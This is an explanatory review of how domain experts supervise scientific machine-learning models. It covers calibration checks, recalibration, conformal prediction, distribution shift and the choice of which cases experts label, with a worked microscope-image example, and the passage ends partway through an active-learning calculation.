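# Expert supervision of machine-learning models in science: reducing bias, improving uncertainty estimates and catching malfunctions

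## What expert supervision of a scientific model involves

Expert supervision of a machine-learning model means that a person with domain knowledge examines, corrects or stops the model's work during training or use. Much of the literature calls this keeping a human in the loop. The expert might be a radiologist who relabels X-ray scans or a materials scientist who redirects an experiment run by software. Either way, the model handles far more cases than the expert has time to look at, and it is often wrong even when its reported confidence is high.

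Most scientific models make predictions. The best known is AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's structure from its amino-acid sequence. Its database offers predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, according to King (2026) in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*. Other models interpret medical images, forecast weather or stand in for simulations that take too long to run. Some choose experiments, and systems built on large language models also plan analyses, write the code for them and draft reports. King points out that people still supply a predictive model with its problem, training data and measure of success. A fault in any of these is therefore a human fault, which the model repeats many times.

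*Machine Learning* (Duarte, Seljak and Terao, 2025), a review chapter for particle physicists, describes a typical case. A detector records deposits of energy, and a physicist wants to know which came from electrons and which from protons. Nobody can write a formula that tells them apart, but a simulator can produce deposits of known origin. An algorithm trains a neural network on these simulated deposits by adjusting the network's internal parameters, step by step, until its outputs match the known labels as closely as possible. For a new deposit, the network returns a number, and the physicist picks a threshold above which the deposit counts as a proton. Raising the threshold means fewer electrons are mistaken for protons, but more real protons are missed.

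The simulator is never quite right, so real deposits differ from simulated ones. A difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is now used on is called a distribution shift. Duarte and colleagues argue that flawed training data may only make the classifier weaker. It is more serious if physicists measure the error rates on one kind of data and use the classifier on another, because then the error rates are wrong too. The solution is to check the model against real data, which in many sciences means asking someone who can recognise the right answer. An expert's judgement of the right answer for one case is called an expert label, and it may itself be wrong.

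### An example

A hypothetical laboratory has 10,000 microscope images and wants to know which of them show a certain defect and how many do. A classifier gives each image a score between 0 and 1, meant as the probability that the defect is present, and the laboratory flags every image that scores above 0.5.

| Score | Images | Flagged as defective |
|---|---|---|
| about 0.95 | 2,000 | yes |
| about 0.65 | 1,000 | yes |
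| about 0.10 | 7,000 | no |

That makes 3,000 flagged images. An expert has time to examine a few hundred of the 10,000.

The laboratory cannot tell from the table whether the scores are well calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. For example, of the predictions given 80% probability, 80% should prove true. To check this, experts label an audit sample, a set of cases drawn at random regardless of the model's confidence, and use it to measure the model's errors. If the scores are off, recalibration adjusts them to match the observed results without retraining the model.

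### Where a stated uncertainty comes from

An uncertainty-aware model gives a probability or a range with each prediction. A classifier produces a probability with almost no extra work, because the usual training procedure pushes its output towards the frequency of each label among similar training cases. The probability can still be badly wrong for a particular case. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) shows two photographs that an image-recognition network misclassified, one as a typewriter keyboard with 83% certainty and the other as a stone wall with almost 88%.

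Other methods try to do better, or to supply a range where an ordinary model would give a single number:

- A Gaussian process starts from an assumption about how closely results at neighbouring settings resemble each other. It then gives a best guess and a range for any new setting, typically narrow near existing measurements and wide far from them.
- A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its internal weights in place of single values, and averages the predictions that follow. Duarte and colleagues are cool about the foundations, because nobody has much insight into what the weights of a deep network mean and the starting distribution is therefore hard to justify. They allow that the resulting model may work well anyway.
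- An ensemble is a group of models, often copies of one network that began training from different random values. The more its members disagree about a case, the greater the stated uncertainty.

Ensembles and Bayesian networks take a lot of computing resources to run. *Uncertainty Guided Online Ensemble for Non-stationary Data Streams in Fusion Science* (2025) calls them impractical where memory is limited or predictions have to arrive in real time. *ElemeNet* (2026), which describes a chemistry model, uses a less demanding ensemble whose members share every layer except the last.

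Agreement within an ensemble is limited evidence that its prediction is correct, because its members usually learn from the same data and can all be wrong where those data are misleading. Duarte and colleagues similarly warn physicists that a spread over network parameters has little to do with what they mean by systematic uncertainty, such as the uncertainty from an error in the detector simulation.

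### Uncertainty that labels can reduce, and uncertainty that they cannot

Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty that more data or knowledge would reduce. Aleatoric uncertainty is noise in the thing measured. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the difference by asking whether a coin will land heads or tails and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili may be equally unsure about both, but a dictionary would settle only the second question.

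The difference matters in practice to an expert with little time. If the 1,000 images scored about 0.65 come from a type of sample that was rare in the training data, expert labels for some of them should improve the model. If the images are too blurred to show the defect, labelling them is mostly wasted effort.

A sharper microscope might help with the blurred images, though, so the distinction between reducible and irreducible uncertainty becomes less clear. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give an example of two classes that overlap when the model has one measurement per object but separate cleanly when it has two, so uncertainty that looked irreducible disappears. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) reaches a similar view from statistics, that what counts as reducible depends heavily on what one counts as knowledge. Physicists may find the terms reversed. In a running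 experiment, the statistical error shrinks as data accumulate and the systematic error does not, whereas the machine-learning literature treats the statistical part as irreducible. Duarte and colleagues explain that physicists are thinking of more data from the same apparatus, while machine-learning researchers are thinking of new kinds of data.

### What "bias" refers to

In its basic sense, bias is systematic error in one direction. It can affect a model's predictions, as when the classifier scores every image from one microscope too high, or an estimate based on those predictions, such as the share of all images that show the defect. One can occur without the other. A classifier may misjudge many images and still give the right total if its false alarms balance its misses. It may also look accurate on individual images but miss defects in a small share of the 7,000 low-scoring images,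 which pulls the total well below the truth.

People also call training data biased when the mix of cases is skewed. This is a cause of error, and Duarte and colleagues show how it works. A classifier's score approximates

p(defect | image) = p(image | defect) × p(defect) / p(image),

where p(defect) is the frequency of defects in the training set. Practitioners often train on equal numbers of each class. If real defects are rare, a classifier trained that way will give scores that are too high throughout. Bayes' theorem can convert the scores from one frequency to the other, provided that both are known, but the real frequency may be the very thing the laboratory is trying to find out.

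Expert bias is a systematic error in an expert's judgment. If an expert labels every scratch as a defect, a model trained on those labels will learn to do the same. A related weakness is automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output even when they have reason to doubt it.

### Where an expert can enter

Before training, an expert helps choose the question, the data and the definition of a correct label. The most useful advice at this stage may be not to use a model at all. Chen, Bhatt and colleagues (2022) acknowledge this possibility in *Perspectives on Incorporating Expert Feedback into Model Updates*, then set it aside.

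Chen and colleagues study what happens once a first model exists. Experts can comment on single cases ("this scan shows a tumour") or on the domain in general ("turning the image must not change the answer"). Someone then has to translate the comment into a change to the training data, the loss function (the measure of error that training minimises) or the model's parameters. The simplest way to apply the comment about turning images is to add rotated copies to the training data. Chen and colleagues found that the techniques for making such changes are well developed, but that research on them seldom involves asking doctors or other experts from outside computing. They also cover methods in which an algorithm selects cases for an expert to label because the answers should be informative. Each selected case is called a query.

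Once a model is in use, it can pass individual cases to the expert to decide, which is called handover or deferral. The laboratory might hand over images that score near 0.65 and let the classifier decide the rest, but this is sensible only if the classifier's high and low scores are reliable.

An expert can also steer an experiment while it runs. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions, totaling more than 50 active hours, in which software agents mapped nanoparticle films with an X-ray beam. A Gaussian process chose where to measure next. A single scientist gave the agents goals in ordinary language and changed those goals during the work, asking at one point for the spot with the strongest signal and at another for the edge of a region.

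Once a model has produced a result, experts check the claims based on it. Automated research systems can produce more studies than anyone can read, and many may have faulty methods or unsupported claims. *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (2026) presents a visual tool that points human reviewers to the outputs most likely to matter or to be wrong.

### Approving each step or watching with the power to stop

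At any of these points, the work may need the expert's approval to continue, or it may continue unless the expert intervenes. Writers on autonomous weapons call the first arrangement "in the loop" and the second "on the loop". Requiring approval limits the work to the expert's pace, and an expert who approves hundreds of routine steps may stop reading them. Monitoring takes less effort, but it protects only against faults that the expert notices in time.

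King grades scientific systems from 0 to 5 by how much people intervene. At level 2, a system may propose experiments, but people select, approve and pass on information throughout. At level 3, it chooses and runs experiments by itself, within a question, permitted actions and operating limits that people set beforehand. At level 4, people set only broad goals, resources, ethical limits and points for review. A higher level does not mean a better system, and a very capable system may stay under close supervision for safety or legal reasons.

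A project can also mix the two arrangements, and the harm a mistake could cause is a reasonable guide to the mix. A false sentence in a draft is easy to delete, but King notes that a wrong command to a laboratory robot can damage equipment or create a hazard. The agents at the X-ray beam worked under written project rules that included approval requirements.

### Origins

Researchers developed active learning because unlabelled data are often plentiful while labels are slow and costly to obtain. The field's key idea, according to Settles (2009) in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, is that an algorithm can reach greater accuracy with fewer labels if it may choose the data it learns from. The algorithm selects unlabelled examples, and a human annotator labels them.

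In interactive machine learning, the person takes more of the initiative. Fails and Olsen (2003), in *Interactive Machine Learning*, proposed a cycle in which users train a classifier, look at what it does and correct it. Their tool, Crayons, let people create camera-based interfaces by a method modelled on painting. Creating such interfaces had previously required knowledge of image processing.

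In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses experiments, robots run them, and the results guide the next choice. King traces the idea to two "robot scientists". Adam, described in papers of 2004 and 2009, worked with competing hypotheses about yeast genes, ran experiments to distinguish between them and revised their probabilities. Eve, from 2015, applied a similar cycle to the search for drugs, and King regards it as the direct ancestor of today's self-driving laboratories. King was the lead author of the Adam papers, so he is describing a history he took part in. Many later laboratories rely on Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each experiment using a model that predicts both the result and its uncertainty.

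### Does the science stay under human control?

The philosopher Paul Humphreys argued that machine learning can push people away from the centre of science. A deep network builds its own internal representation of the data. Many nodes together represent each feature, and the features need not match any concept scientists have. Unless someone can translate these features into the terms of the discipline, scientists cannot judge them by its standards.

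Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, recasts this worry as a loss of "epistemic control" and gives two conditions for such control. Under the tracking condition, a method must work in accordance with standards that scientists in the field accept, and they must be able to establish that it does. Under the tracing condition, at least one scientist must be able to explain, by those standards, how the method reached its result. Biologists can meet both conditions for the polymerase chain reaction, a routine way of copying DNA. Control comes in degrees, and having a person in the loop does not guarantee it. In one of Ratti's examples of failure, a network sorts medical images into cancer and non-cancer using non-medical information left in the images by mistake. The network may be highly accurate, but it does not track anything an oncologist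 would accept as a reason.

Ratti nevertheless thinks Humphreys is too pessimistic, because how much harm opacity does depends on the goal. In cancer genomics, an opaque model cannot explain how a cancer works, since biologists cannot match its parts to genes, proteins and their interactions. Sorting tumours into molecular classes does not require that match, and researchers can compare the classes with clinical and laboratory measurements. Ratti concludes that people have real but partial control over models. They make the choices that shape a model, such as whether to treat a missed tumour as worse than a false alarm, but models can also influence biologists, who may come to favour questions of prediction after adopting models that predict well and explain poorly.

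The argument from goals holds only if scientists have some way to establish that the predictions meet their standards, as Ratti grants. His cancer example suggests that this is demanding. The network would pass a test on more images containing the same stray information, but it would fail on images from a hospital that leaves no such traces. To discover this, somebody has to obtain those images and find a person who can recognise a tumour.

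## Testing and repairing the model's stated uncertainty

To check the classifier's scores, an expert labels an audit sample of 500 of the laboratory's 10,000 microscope images.

### The reliability table

A reliability table groups the labelled images by score and compares each score with the share of images in that group that show the defect. A reliability diagram plots the same comparison.

| Score | Images labelled | Defects found | Observed frequency | 95% range for the true frequency |
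|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 75 | 75% | 66% to 82% |
| 0.65 | 50 | 25 | 50% | 37% to 63% |
| 0.10 | 350 | 25 | 7.1% | 5% to 10% |

The scores are too high in every row, and the gap is widest at the top. If the score of 0.95 were right, about 100 of the 2,000 images in that group would be false alarms, but the audit suggests about 500 are.

A score of 0.95 means odds of 19 to 1, but the observed odds are 3 to 1, so the classifier overstates them about sixfold. At scores of 0.65 and 0.10, it overstates them less than twofold. Training on equal numbers of defective and sound images could have inflated the scores, but it would inflate the odds by the same factor in every row, so it cannot be the whole explanation.

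The last column gives a Wilson interval, a standard range for a proportion estimated from a sample. The score of 0.65 lies just outside its range, but 0.10 lies just inside, so the classifier may be right about the low-scoring images. If the expert had labelled only ten images in the middle group and found five defects, the range would run from 24% to 76%, which rules out very little. Halving the width of a range takes about four times as many labels.

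### Expected calibration error

Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the table into one number. It is the average gap between stated and observed frequency, with each group, or bin, weighted by its share of the cases:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |o_b − s_b|

Here n is the number of labelled cases, n_b the number in bin b, o_b the observed frequency of defects in that bin and s_b its average score. For the audit sample,

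ECE = 0.2 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.15 + 0.7 × 0.029 = 0.075.

The scores are therefore off by 7.5 percentage points on average. With more than two classes, practitioners usually compare the model's confidence in its chosen class with how often that class is correct.

Even a perfectly calibrated classifier would show some error by chance, because positive and negative gaps don't cancel in the ECE. With these scores and a sample of this size, its ECE would be about 0.018, so 0.075 is well beyond chance.

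The result also depends on how the analyst divides the scores into bins. Bins of equal width can be nearly empty, as *Simulation-based inference via telescoping ratio estimation for trawl processes* (2025) points out, which makes their frequencies hard to estimate. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that the binned estimate can be too high or too low in a finite sample, and that adding bins does not always help. The best number of bins grows only with the cube root of the sample size, according to *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024), so eight times as many labels justify about twice as many bins. *Estimating Expected Calibration Errors* (2021) compared several ways of calculating the error and advises against using any of them on very small samples. On samples larger than 300, many of them performed about equally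 well.

A model can have a low ECE and still be useless. A quarter of the audited images are defective, so a classifier that scored every image 0.25 would have an ECE of zero on this sample, but its scores would not separate defective images from sound ones.

### Ranges for numerical predictions

Many scientific models predict a quantity and give a range for it. The equivalent test for these models is coverage, the share of true values that fall inside the stated ranges. If a model gives 68% ranges, about 68% of the true values should fall inside them. A lower share means the ranges are too narrow, and a higher share means they are too wide.

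Astronomers have thoroughly tested models' stated uncertainty on redshift, the stretching of a galaxy's light that indicates its distance. A spectrum gives an accurate redshift but takes a lot of telescope time, so models estimate redshifts from brightness in a few colour bands, and astronomers check the estimates on galaxies that have spectra. *Improving Generalization and Uncertainty Quantification of Photometric Redshift Models* (2026) measures coverage, the share of galaxies whose true redshift falls within the model's stated range, separately in narrow slices of redshift, because ranges that are too wide in one slice can offset ranges that are too narrow in another when all galaxies are counted together.

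A more detailed test is the probability integral transform. For each galaxy, the astronomer calculates how much of the predicted distribution lies below the true redshift. If the predictions are calibrated, these values spread evenly between 0 and 1. *Search for quasar pairs with Gaia astrometric data. II* (2026) explains how to read a histogram of them:

- A U shape means that the predicted distributions are too narrow.
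- A hump in the middle means that they are too broad.
- Spikes at 0 or 1 usually come from severe errors, where the true redshift lies at the extreme edge of the prediction.

*MAHA-z* (2026) gives a rule of thumb based on the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of these values and that of a uniform distribution. A gap below 0.02 is excellent, but if the gap is above 0.05, the stated uncertainty should not be accepted as it stands.

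The quasar model came close to an even spread on both of its test samples. *Beyond Point Photo-$z$ Estimates* (2026) tested a different model on data from DESI, a large survey of galaxy spectra. Miscalibration was worst at low redshift, where too many galaxies had true redshifts near the top of the predicted distribution or above it. Because the miscalibration varied with redshift, the researchers recalibrated each redshift bin separately. A good histogram is limited evidence, since a model that gave every galaxy the overall distribution of redshifts would also produce one.

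### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

Recalibration needs a calibration set, which is a set of labelled cases that the model did not train on. The laboratory can use part of the audit sample for this, but it should keep the rest to check the result, because a recalibration nearly always looks good on the labels used to fit it. The calculations below use all 500 labels only to keep the arithmetic simple.

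Platt scaling starts by converting each score p to its log-odds, z = ln(p / (1 − p)). The analyst then finds the two numbers a and b for which

recalibrated probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(az + b))

fits the expert labels best. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) names this as one of the two most popular methods, along with isotonic regression. On the audit sample, a comes to about 0.72 and b to about −0.87. The scores of 0.95, 0.65 and 0.10 become 0.78, 0.40 and 0.08, and the ECE on the same images falls from 0.075 to about 0.02.

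The middle group's score has dropped below 0.5, so the laboratory's rule would no longer flag its 1,000 images, although the expert found defects in half of the 50 sampled. The fit has only two adjustable numbers, so it cannot match all three frequencies exactly, and it is worst for this group, which is the smallest. It would be sensible to have more images from this group labelled before anyone changes what gets flagged.

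Temperature scaling is a simpler version of Platt scaling that divides the log-odds by a single number. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that it beat more flexible versions on most of the image and document tasks tested. It would be a poor choice for the laboratory because dividing by a number above 1 pulls every score towards 0.5. This would raise the score of 0.10, which the audit suggests is already a little high.

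Isotonic regression assumes only that the true frequency never falls as the score rises. The analyst goes through the cases in order of score and merges two neighbouring groups whenever the higher-scoring one has the lower observed frequency. The laboratory's frequencies already rise with the score, so isotonic regression leaves them at 0.75, 0.50 and 0.071. If the expert had found only 2 defects among the 50 images in the middle group, the method would merge that group with the 350 low-scoring images and give both a frequency of 27/400, or about 0.07.

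This freedom helps when the distortion has an odd shape, but with few labels the method fits chance variation. Neither method guarantees anything about the next image or makes the classifier much better at telling defects from sound material.

Models that predict numbers need a similar repair for their error bars. Jacobs, Schultz and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning Materials Properties with Accurate Predictions, Uncertainty Estimates, Domain Guidance*, built models for 33 properties of materials. Each model is a random forest, an ensemble of decision trees, and the spread among the trees' predictions gives a raw error bar. Jacobs and colleagues divide each prediction's actual error by its error bar, and rescale the error bars linearly until these ratios follow a standard bell curve as closely as possible.

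That approach is reasonable when the errors roughly follow a bell curve. *When Active Learning Fails* (2025) compared two recalibration methods on materials models. One brought miscalibration close to zero on test data similar to the training data. The other failed on predictions of band gaps, an electronic property, because the errors did not follow a bell curve.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction produces ranges, or sets of possible labels, with a mathematical guarantee that does not depend on the model being good. *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift* (2026) gives the standard recipe. Suppose a chemist wants 90% ranges for predicted melting points and has 99 measured compounds that the model has not seen:

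1. For each compound, calculate how far the prediction is from the measurement.
2. Sort the 99 errors from smallest to largest.
3. Multiply 99 + 1 by 0.9, rounding up if necessary, and take the error in that position. Here it is the 90th.
4. If that error is 12 degrees, give every new prediction a range of 12 degrees either way.

If the new compound is exchangeable with the 99, meaning that any order of the 100 compounds was equally likely, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The probability that it is among the lowest 90 is therefore at least 90%, and at most 91% if no two errors are equal.

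The guarantee holds on average over many possible calibration sets and many new cases. A chemist with only one calibration set of 99 compounds may well get ranges whose real coverage is anywhere from about 83% to 95%.

The coverage guarantee is also an average over easy and hard cases, which matters a great deal for the microscope images. A common measure of a classifier's error is one minus the probability it gives to the true label. With 500 labels and a 90% target, the threshold is the 451st smallest error, which is 0.90. Images scored 0.95 then get the single label "defect", and all the others get both "defect" and "no defect". These sets contain the right label for 95% of the audit sample, which is above the target. But 8,000 of the 10,000 images get both labels, which is useless, and the single labels given to the other 2,000 are wrong a quarter of the time.

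*Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) also warns physicists that coverage does not hold for any particular input and that the method does not control what happens outside the range of the calibration data. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) reports that, in a test on synthetic data, one method covered the true label 90% of the time overall, but about 79% for hard cases and 95% for easy ones.

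Separate thresholds for different groups can help, but they require more labels. *Monte Carlo conformal prediction for quantifying uncertainty in radio galaxy classification* (2026) describes a version with one threshold per class, but the researchers had too few labelled galaxies to use it. In chemistry, *Flexible Uncertainty Calibration for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials* (2025) tested models that predict the forces between atoms. Ordinary conformal prediction changed only the overall scale of the uncertainties, whereas a more flexible version also captured local patterns of error with almost no extra computation.

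### Why a repair fails when the data change

Every repair described so far learns a relationship between the model's output and the truth from one set of cases. After a distribution shift, that relationship may no longer hold, and the repaired uncertainty estimates can be badly wrong without looking any different.

Suppose the laboratory's supplier improves its process and only 5% of new images show the defect, compared with 25% in the audit sample, while the appearance of defective and sound images stays the same. The overall odds of a defect fall from 1:3 to 1:19. By Bayes' theorem, the odds for each image must fall by the same factor. An image with a recalibrated score of 0.75, or odds of 3:1, therefore now has a correct probability of about 0.32.

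The loss of coverage in real tests varies a lot. *Learning When Black Hole Hair Is Observable* (2026) compared random splits of its data with grouped splits, which keep related cases together so that the test cases are less familiar. Median coverage fell from 0.892 to 0.722 for one black-hole parameter and from 0.965 to 0.851 for another. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) reports a much worse case in models that predict kidney disease. Four out of five models met a 90% coverage target on test patients from the original dataset, but coverage was below 30% for all five on a second cohort from a demonstration version of a hospital database.

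When the mix of true answers changes but nothing else does, reweighting can restore the guarantee. *Conformal Prediction for Molecular Properties under Label Shift* (2026) estimates the new mix and gives more weight to calibration cases whose answers have become more common. In a test on a solubility dataset, this recovered much of the lost coverage without retraining the model. The correction does not apply when the images themselves change, as they do with a new microscope. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) recommends collecting a new representative calibration set for each setting, which requires more labels from the expert.

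The calibration set can also be unrepresentative from the start. *Euclid Data Release 1 (DR1)* (2026), from the Euclid space telescope's survey of galaxies, could check its redshift distributions only on galaxies with spectra, which differ from the rest, particularly in brightness. It therefore degraded the measurements of those galaxies to resemble the survey's expected data and repeated the test. To get calibrated distributions, it had to increase the stated brightness errors in one catalogue by 20%. The recalibration was simple, but someone had to know how the galaxies with spectra differed from the others in the survey.

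A model can also flag unfamiliar cases. Jacobs and colleagues attach such a flag to each of their materials models, based on how far a new material's features are from the training data. Until recently, researchers had done little systematic testing of uncertainty estimates on unfamiliar materials. *Benchmarking GNNs for OOD Materials Property Prediction with Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) says that no earlier benchmark tested accuracy and uncertainty together on such materials, and provides 1,375 tasks from six datasets to do so.

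### Updating confidence after every correction

When an expert continuously corrects a model, the corrections provide new labels that can be used to update the model's stated uncertainty as the data drift. Bishof, Scheuerman and Michael (2023), in *Closed-Loop Uncertainty*, tested this with a simple task. A person looks at a plot of a falling curve and marks the point where it changes from high to low. A classifier tries to predict the mark and estimates the probability that its prediction is within a set distance of it. The classifier then learns from the person's mark, which is treated as the correct answer, before the next plot.

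Each run had 35 plots in five phases of seven. The curves began as sharp steps, became smooth slopes and then acquired three kinds of noise, so the data drifted from one phase to the next. The classifier started each of the 30 runs with no training data.

The closed-loop method adjusts the classifier's confidence without changing the classifier's calculation. It can raise or lower the confidence by one of several fractions, or leave it unchanged. Reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with rewards, favours adjustments that bring the confidence closer to the share of recent predictions the person accepted as correct.

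Bishof and colleagues scored both versions as 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, so a perfect score is 1. The score improved most, by 68% (from 0.427 to 0.718), when a prediction could be off by up to 8% of the plot's width and still count as correct. The average improvement across all the distances tested was 45%. At the strictest distance, 2% of the width, the score rose only from 0.609 to 0.645.

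The unadjusted confidence was easy to improve on because it was generally far too low, even when the classifier was usually right. The scoring is also lenient, because it compares each confidence with the average accuracy across all 30 runs at that point in the sequence. A method that gave the same correct average for every plot would score perfectly, even if it could not distinguish good predictions from bad ones.

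The closed-loop method did worse than the unadjusted confidence on the first plot of each of the second and third phases, when accuracy dropped sharply. It cannot recognise a change in the data and can adapt only after a person has corrected an error. In a laboratory, a warning may be needed on the first case after a change.

### Asking an expert to learn where the model goes wrong

Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, tried using the expert's knowledge more directly. Their expert studied a model's mistakes and then predicted when it would make more. *Method for Generating Expert Derived Confidence Scores* (Fallon, Yin and Anderson, 2022) describes a pilot with a classifier that uses electricity-grid data to identify whether a generator has tripped (suddenly disconnected).

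The only participant, a power-systems specialist, first studied 62 events on a digital whiteboard, each marked with the true answer and whether the classifier had got it right. The set included false alarms and missed trips, each placed beside similar events that the classifier had handled correctly. He sorted the events into groups and noticed that false alarms often had a bump in the middle of the signal, a large spike, or harmonic distortion. He found no useful pattern in the missed trips.

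He then saw 62 other events without the answers and rated, from 0 to 1, how likely the classifier was to be right about each. This took three hours. He usually began with the classifier's overall record and adjusted for warning signs. He gave one event with a large spike 0.6 because the classifier had been right about only three of the five such events he had studied.

The classifier's own confidence score predicted when it would be right (p = 0.002, where p is the probability of seeing a link at least this strong by chance if none existed). The specialist's ratings did not (p = 0.29), and their weak relationship with correctness was the opposite of the one expected. The average of the two scores predicted correctness slightly better than the classifier's score alone (p < 0.001). A novice's ratings gave no such improvement.

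The combined result is interesting but fragile because it is based on one specialist and 62 events, all from the classifier's training data. A small change in p-values is a poor measure of improvement, and putting both scores into a single regression would have tested more directly whether the specialist added anything. Fallon and colleagues concluded that the learning phase had not taught him where the classifier fails. They planned to add practice with feedback and recruit more experts.

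PNNL's press release *Want Better AI?* (2023) is much more positive. It says that people predicted the system's performance more accurately and that, in some analyses, the confidence score was twice as accurate when a person provided it. The 2022 results do not support those claims, although the release accompanied a later conference presentation that may have included new analyses. PNNL says the project also aims to extend an expert's ratings to similar events that nobody has rated, which would save a lot of time if the ratings were good.

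### When experts disagree or nobody knows the answer

All these tests treat the label as the truth. If two of three experts see a defect in a blurred image, a majority vote labels it defective. Recalibrating on such labels then pushes the classifier towards certainty about images on which experts disagree.

*Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows how calibrating a model against majority votes can hide poor calibration against the full range of annotators' opinions. In a small artificial dataset, temperature scaling on majority votes reduced the expected calibration error measured against those votes from 3.25% to 1.11%, but the error measured against labels drawn in proportion to the annotators' opinions rose from 6.26% to 9.64%. More flexible methods did not help, because they fitted the majority votes more closely.

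The remedy requires only one annotator's label per example. Tao and colleagues tested it on a set of small photographs with about 51 human labels each. Temperature scaling on majority votes left an error of 4.29% for one network, but using one randomly chosen annotator's label for each photograph reduced it to about 1.5%. Across thousands of photographs, these single labels preserve how often people disagree, even though each gives little information about its own photograph. On a set of sentence pairs with 100 labels each, the same change reduced the error from 10.55% to 2.82%. The evidence for scientific experts is weaker because the tests on skin lesions used simulated dermatologists.

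A laboratory that has several experts should keep their individual labels. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (2022) uses such labels to compare the model's probabilities with the spread of human opinion on each case. This comparison needs many labels per case, and the paper acknowledges that a different group of people might have a different spread of opinion.

The meaning of the probability also depends on whether the category itself is vague. Tao and colleagues treat disagreement between experts as part of the task, which makes sense for vague categories. But a crack in a material is either there or not, and experts who split two to one may just be looking at a poor image. They can also all agree and be wrong. If a better microscope or a chemical test can settle the matter, even a few such measurements are a better standard than many opinions.

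Sometimes no such measurement exists. Researchers can then test a model on simulated cases, as particle physicists do, but the test is only as reliable as the simulation. They can also settle for predicting what an expert would say. In the closed-loop study, where to mark the curve was a matter of personal preference. A stated confidence of 80% therefore meant an 80% chance of agreeing with a particular person, and the model would need to be recalibrated for someone with a different preference.

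## Choosing which cases the expert examines

The audit sample covered 500 of the laboratory's 10,000 images, and most of the other 9,500 will never reach an expert. Many sciences have more data than their experts can examine. *Improving ecological inference and uncertainty quantification from camera trap data* (2026) describes a model that scored the body condition of deer in 104,464 photographs in about 40 minutes, which would have taken over five months by hand. A laboratory therefore has to choose which cases its expert sees, and the best choice depends on what the labels are for.

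| Purpose | Cases the expert should see |
|---|---|
| Measuring the model's errors | An audit sample, drawn at random |
| Improving the model | Queries, whose labels should improve predictions for many other cases |
| Getting single decisions right | Handovers, which the expert is more likely than the model to decide correctly |

An image can be worth querying but not worth handing over to the expert, or the reverse. A sharp image of a rare material may be a good query even if the classifier is right about it, because its label is relevant to every other image of that material. An image with a strange scratch found in no other image is a poor query, but it is worth handing over if the expert can recognise the scratch.

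### Random, greedy and uncertainty sampling

The simplest way to choose cases for the expert is random sampling, which gives every unlabelled case the same chance of being selected. A more elaborate method is worth using only if it outperforms random sampling, which some methods fail to do.

Greedy sampling picks the cases with the highest predicted scores. This makes sense when the aim is to find something, such as a promising drug molecule. With greedy sampling, the laboratory would label its images scored 0.95, which would expose false alarms but never a missed defect.

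Uncertainty sampling picks the cases the model is least sure about. With two classes, these are the cases with scores closest to 0.5, so the laboratory would start with the images scored 0.65. This can waste the expert's effort on blurred images.

An ensemble can help to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. If every member gives an image a score of 0.5, its label will not favour one member over another. If half the members give it 0.9 and the other half 0.1, the label will show which half to trust. A method called BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement) measures this:

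BALD(x) = H(average prediction for x) − average of H(each member's prediction for x)

Here x is the candidate case and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For two classes, entropy is 1 bit when the probabilities are equal and 0 when the answer is certain.

*Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues, 2023) showed that BALD can do worse than random sampling. BALD favours cases that reveal the most about the model's parameters, whether or not those parameters affect any prediction that matters. In a large, messy collection, these are often the strangest cases. In a simulation with 100,000 unlabelled points and a budget of 50 labels, BALD produced a much less accurate classifier than random sampling, and in a related test the accuracy of BALD's classifier fell as the collection grew.

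### Expected predictive information gain

Bickford Smith and colleagues propose expected predictive information gain (EPIG), which values a label by its effect on predictions:

EPIG(x) = E[ H(y\* | x\*) − H(y\* | x\*, x, y) ]

The candidate is x, and y is the label the expert might give it. The target x\* is a case drawn at random from those the laboratory wants to predict, and y\* is its unknown label. E is an average over the targets and over the possible values of y, weighted by the probabilities the model gives them. EPIG measures how much the expert's label for the candidate would, on average, reduce the model's uncertainty about a case the laboratory wants to predict.

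Suppose an ensemble has four members, and a single target image represents all the images of interest.

| Image | Members' scores | Average | BALD (bits) | EPIG (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.5 | – | – |
| Blurred candidate | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Odd candidate | 0.9, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.53 | 0 |
| Related candidate | 0.9, 0.9, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.18 |

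The EPIG of the related candidate comes from three steps:

1. If the expert finds a defect in it, the two members that scored it 0.9 become three times as credible as the two that scored it 0.3. Reweighting the members in this way raises the target's score from 0.5 to 0.70.
2. If the expert finds no defect, the members that scored it 0.3 become seven times as credible as the others, because they gave "no defect" a probability of 0.7 rather than 0.1. The target's score falls to 0.20.
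3. The target's entropy is 1 bit now, and would be 0.88 after a defect or 0.72 after no defect. The ensemble gives these outcomes probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, so the expected entropy is 0.82 and the gain is 0.18.

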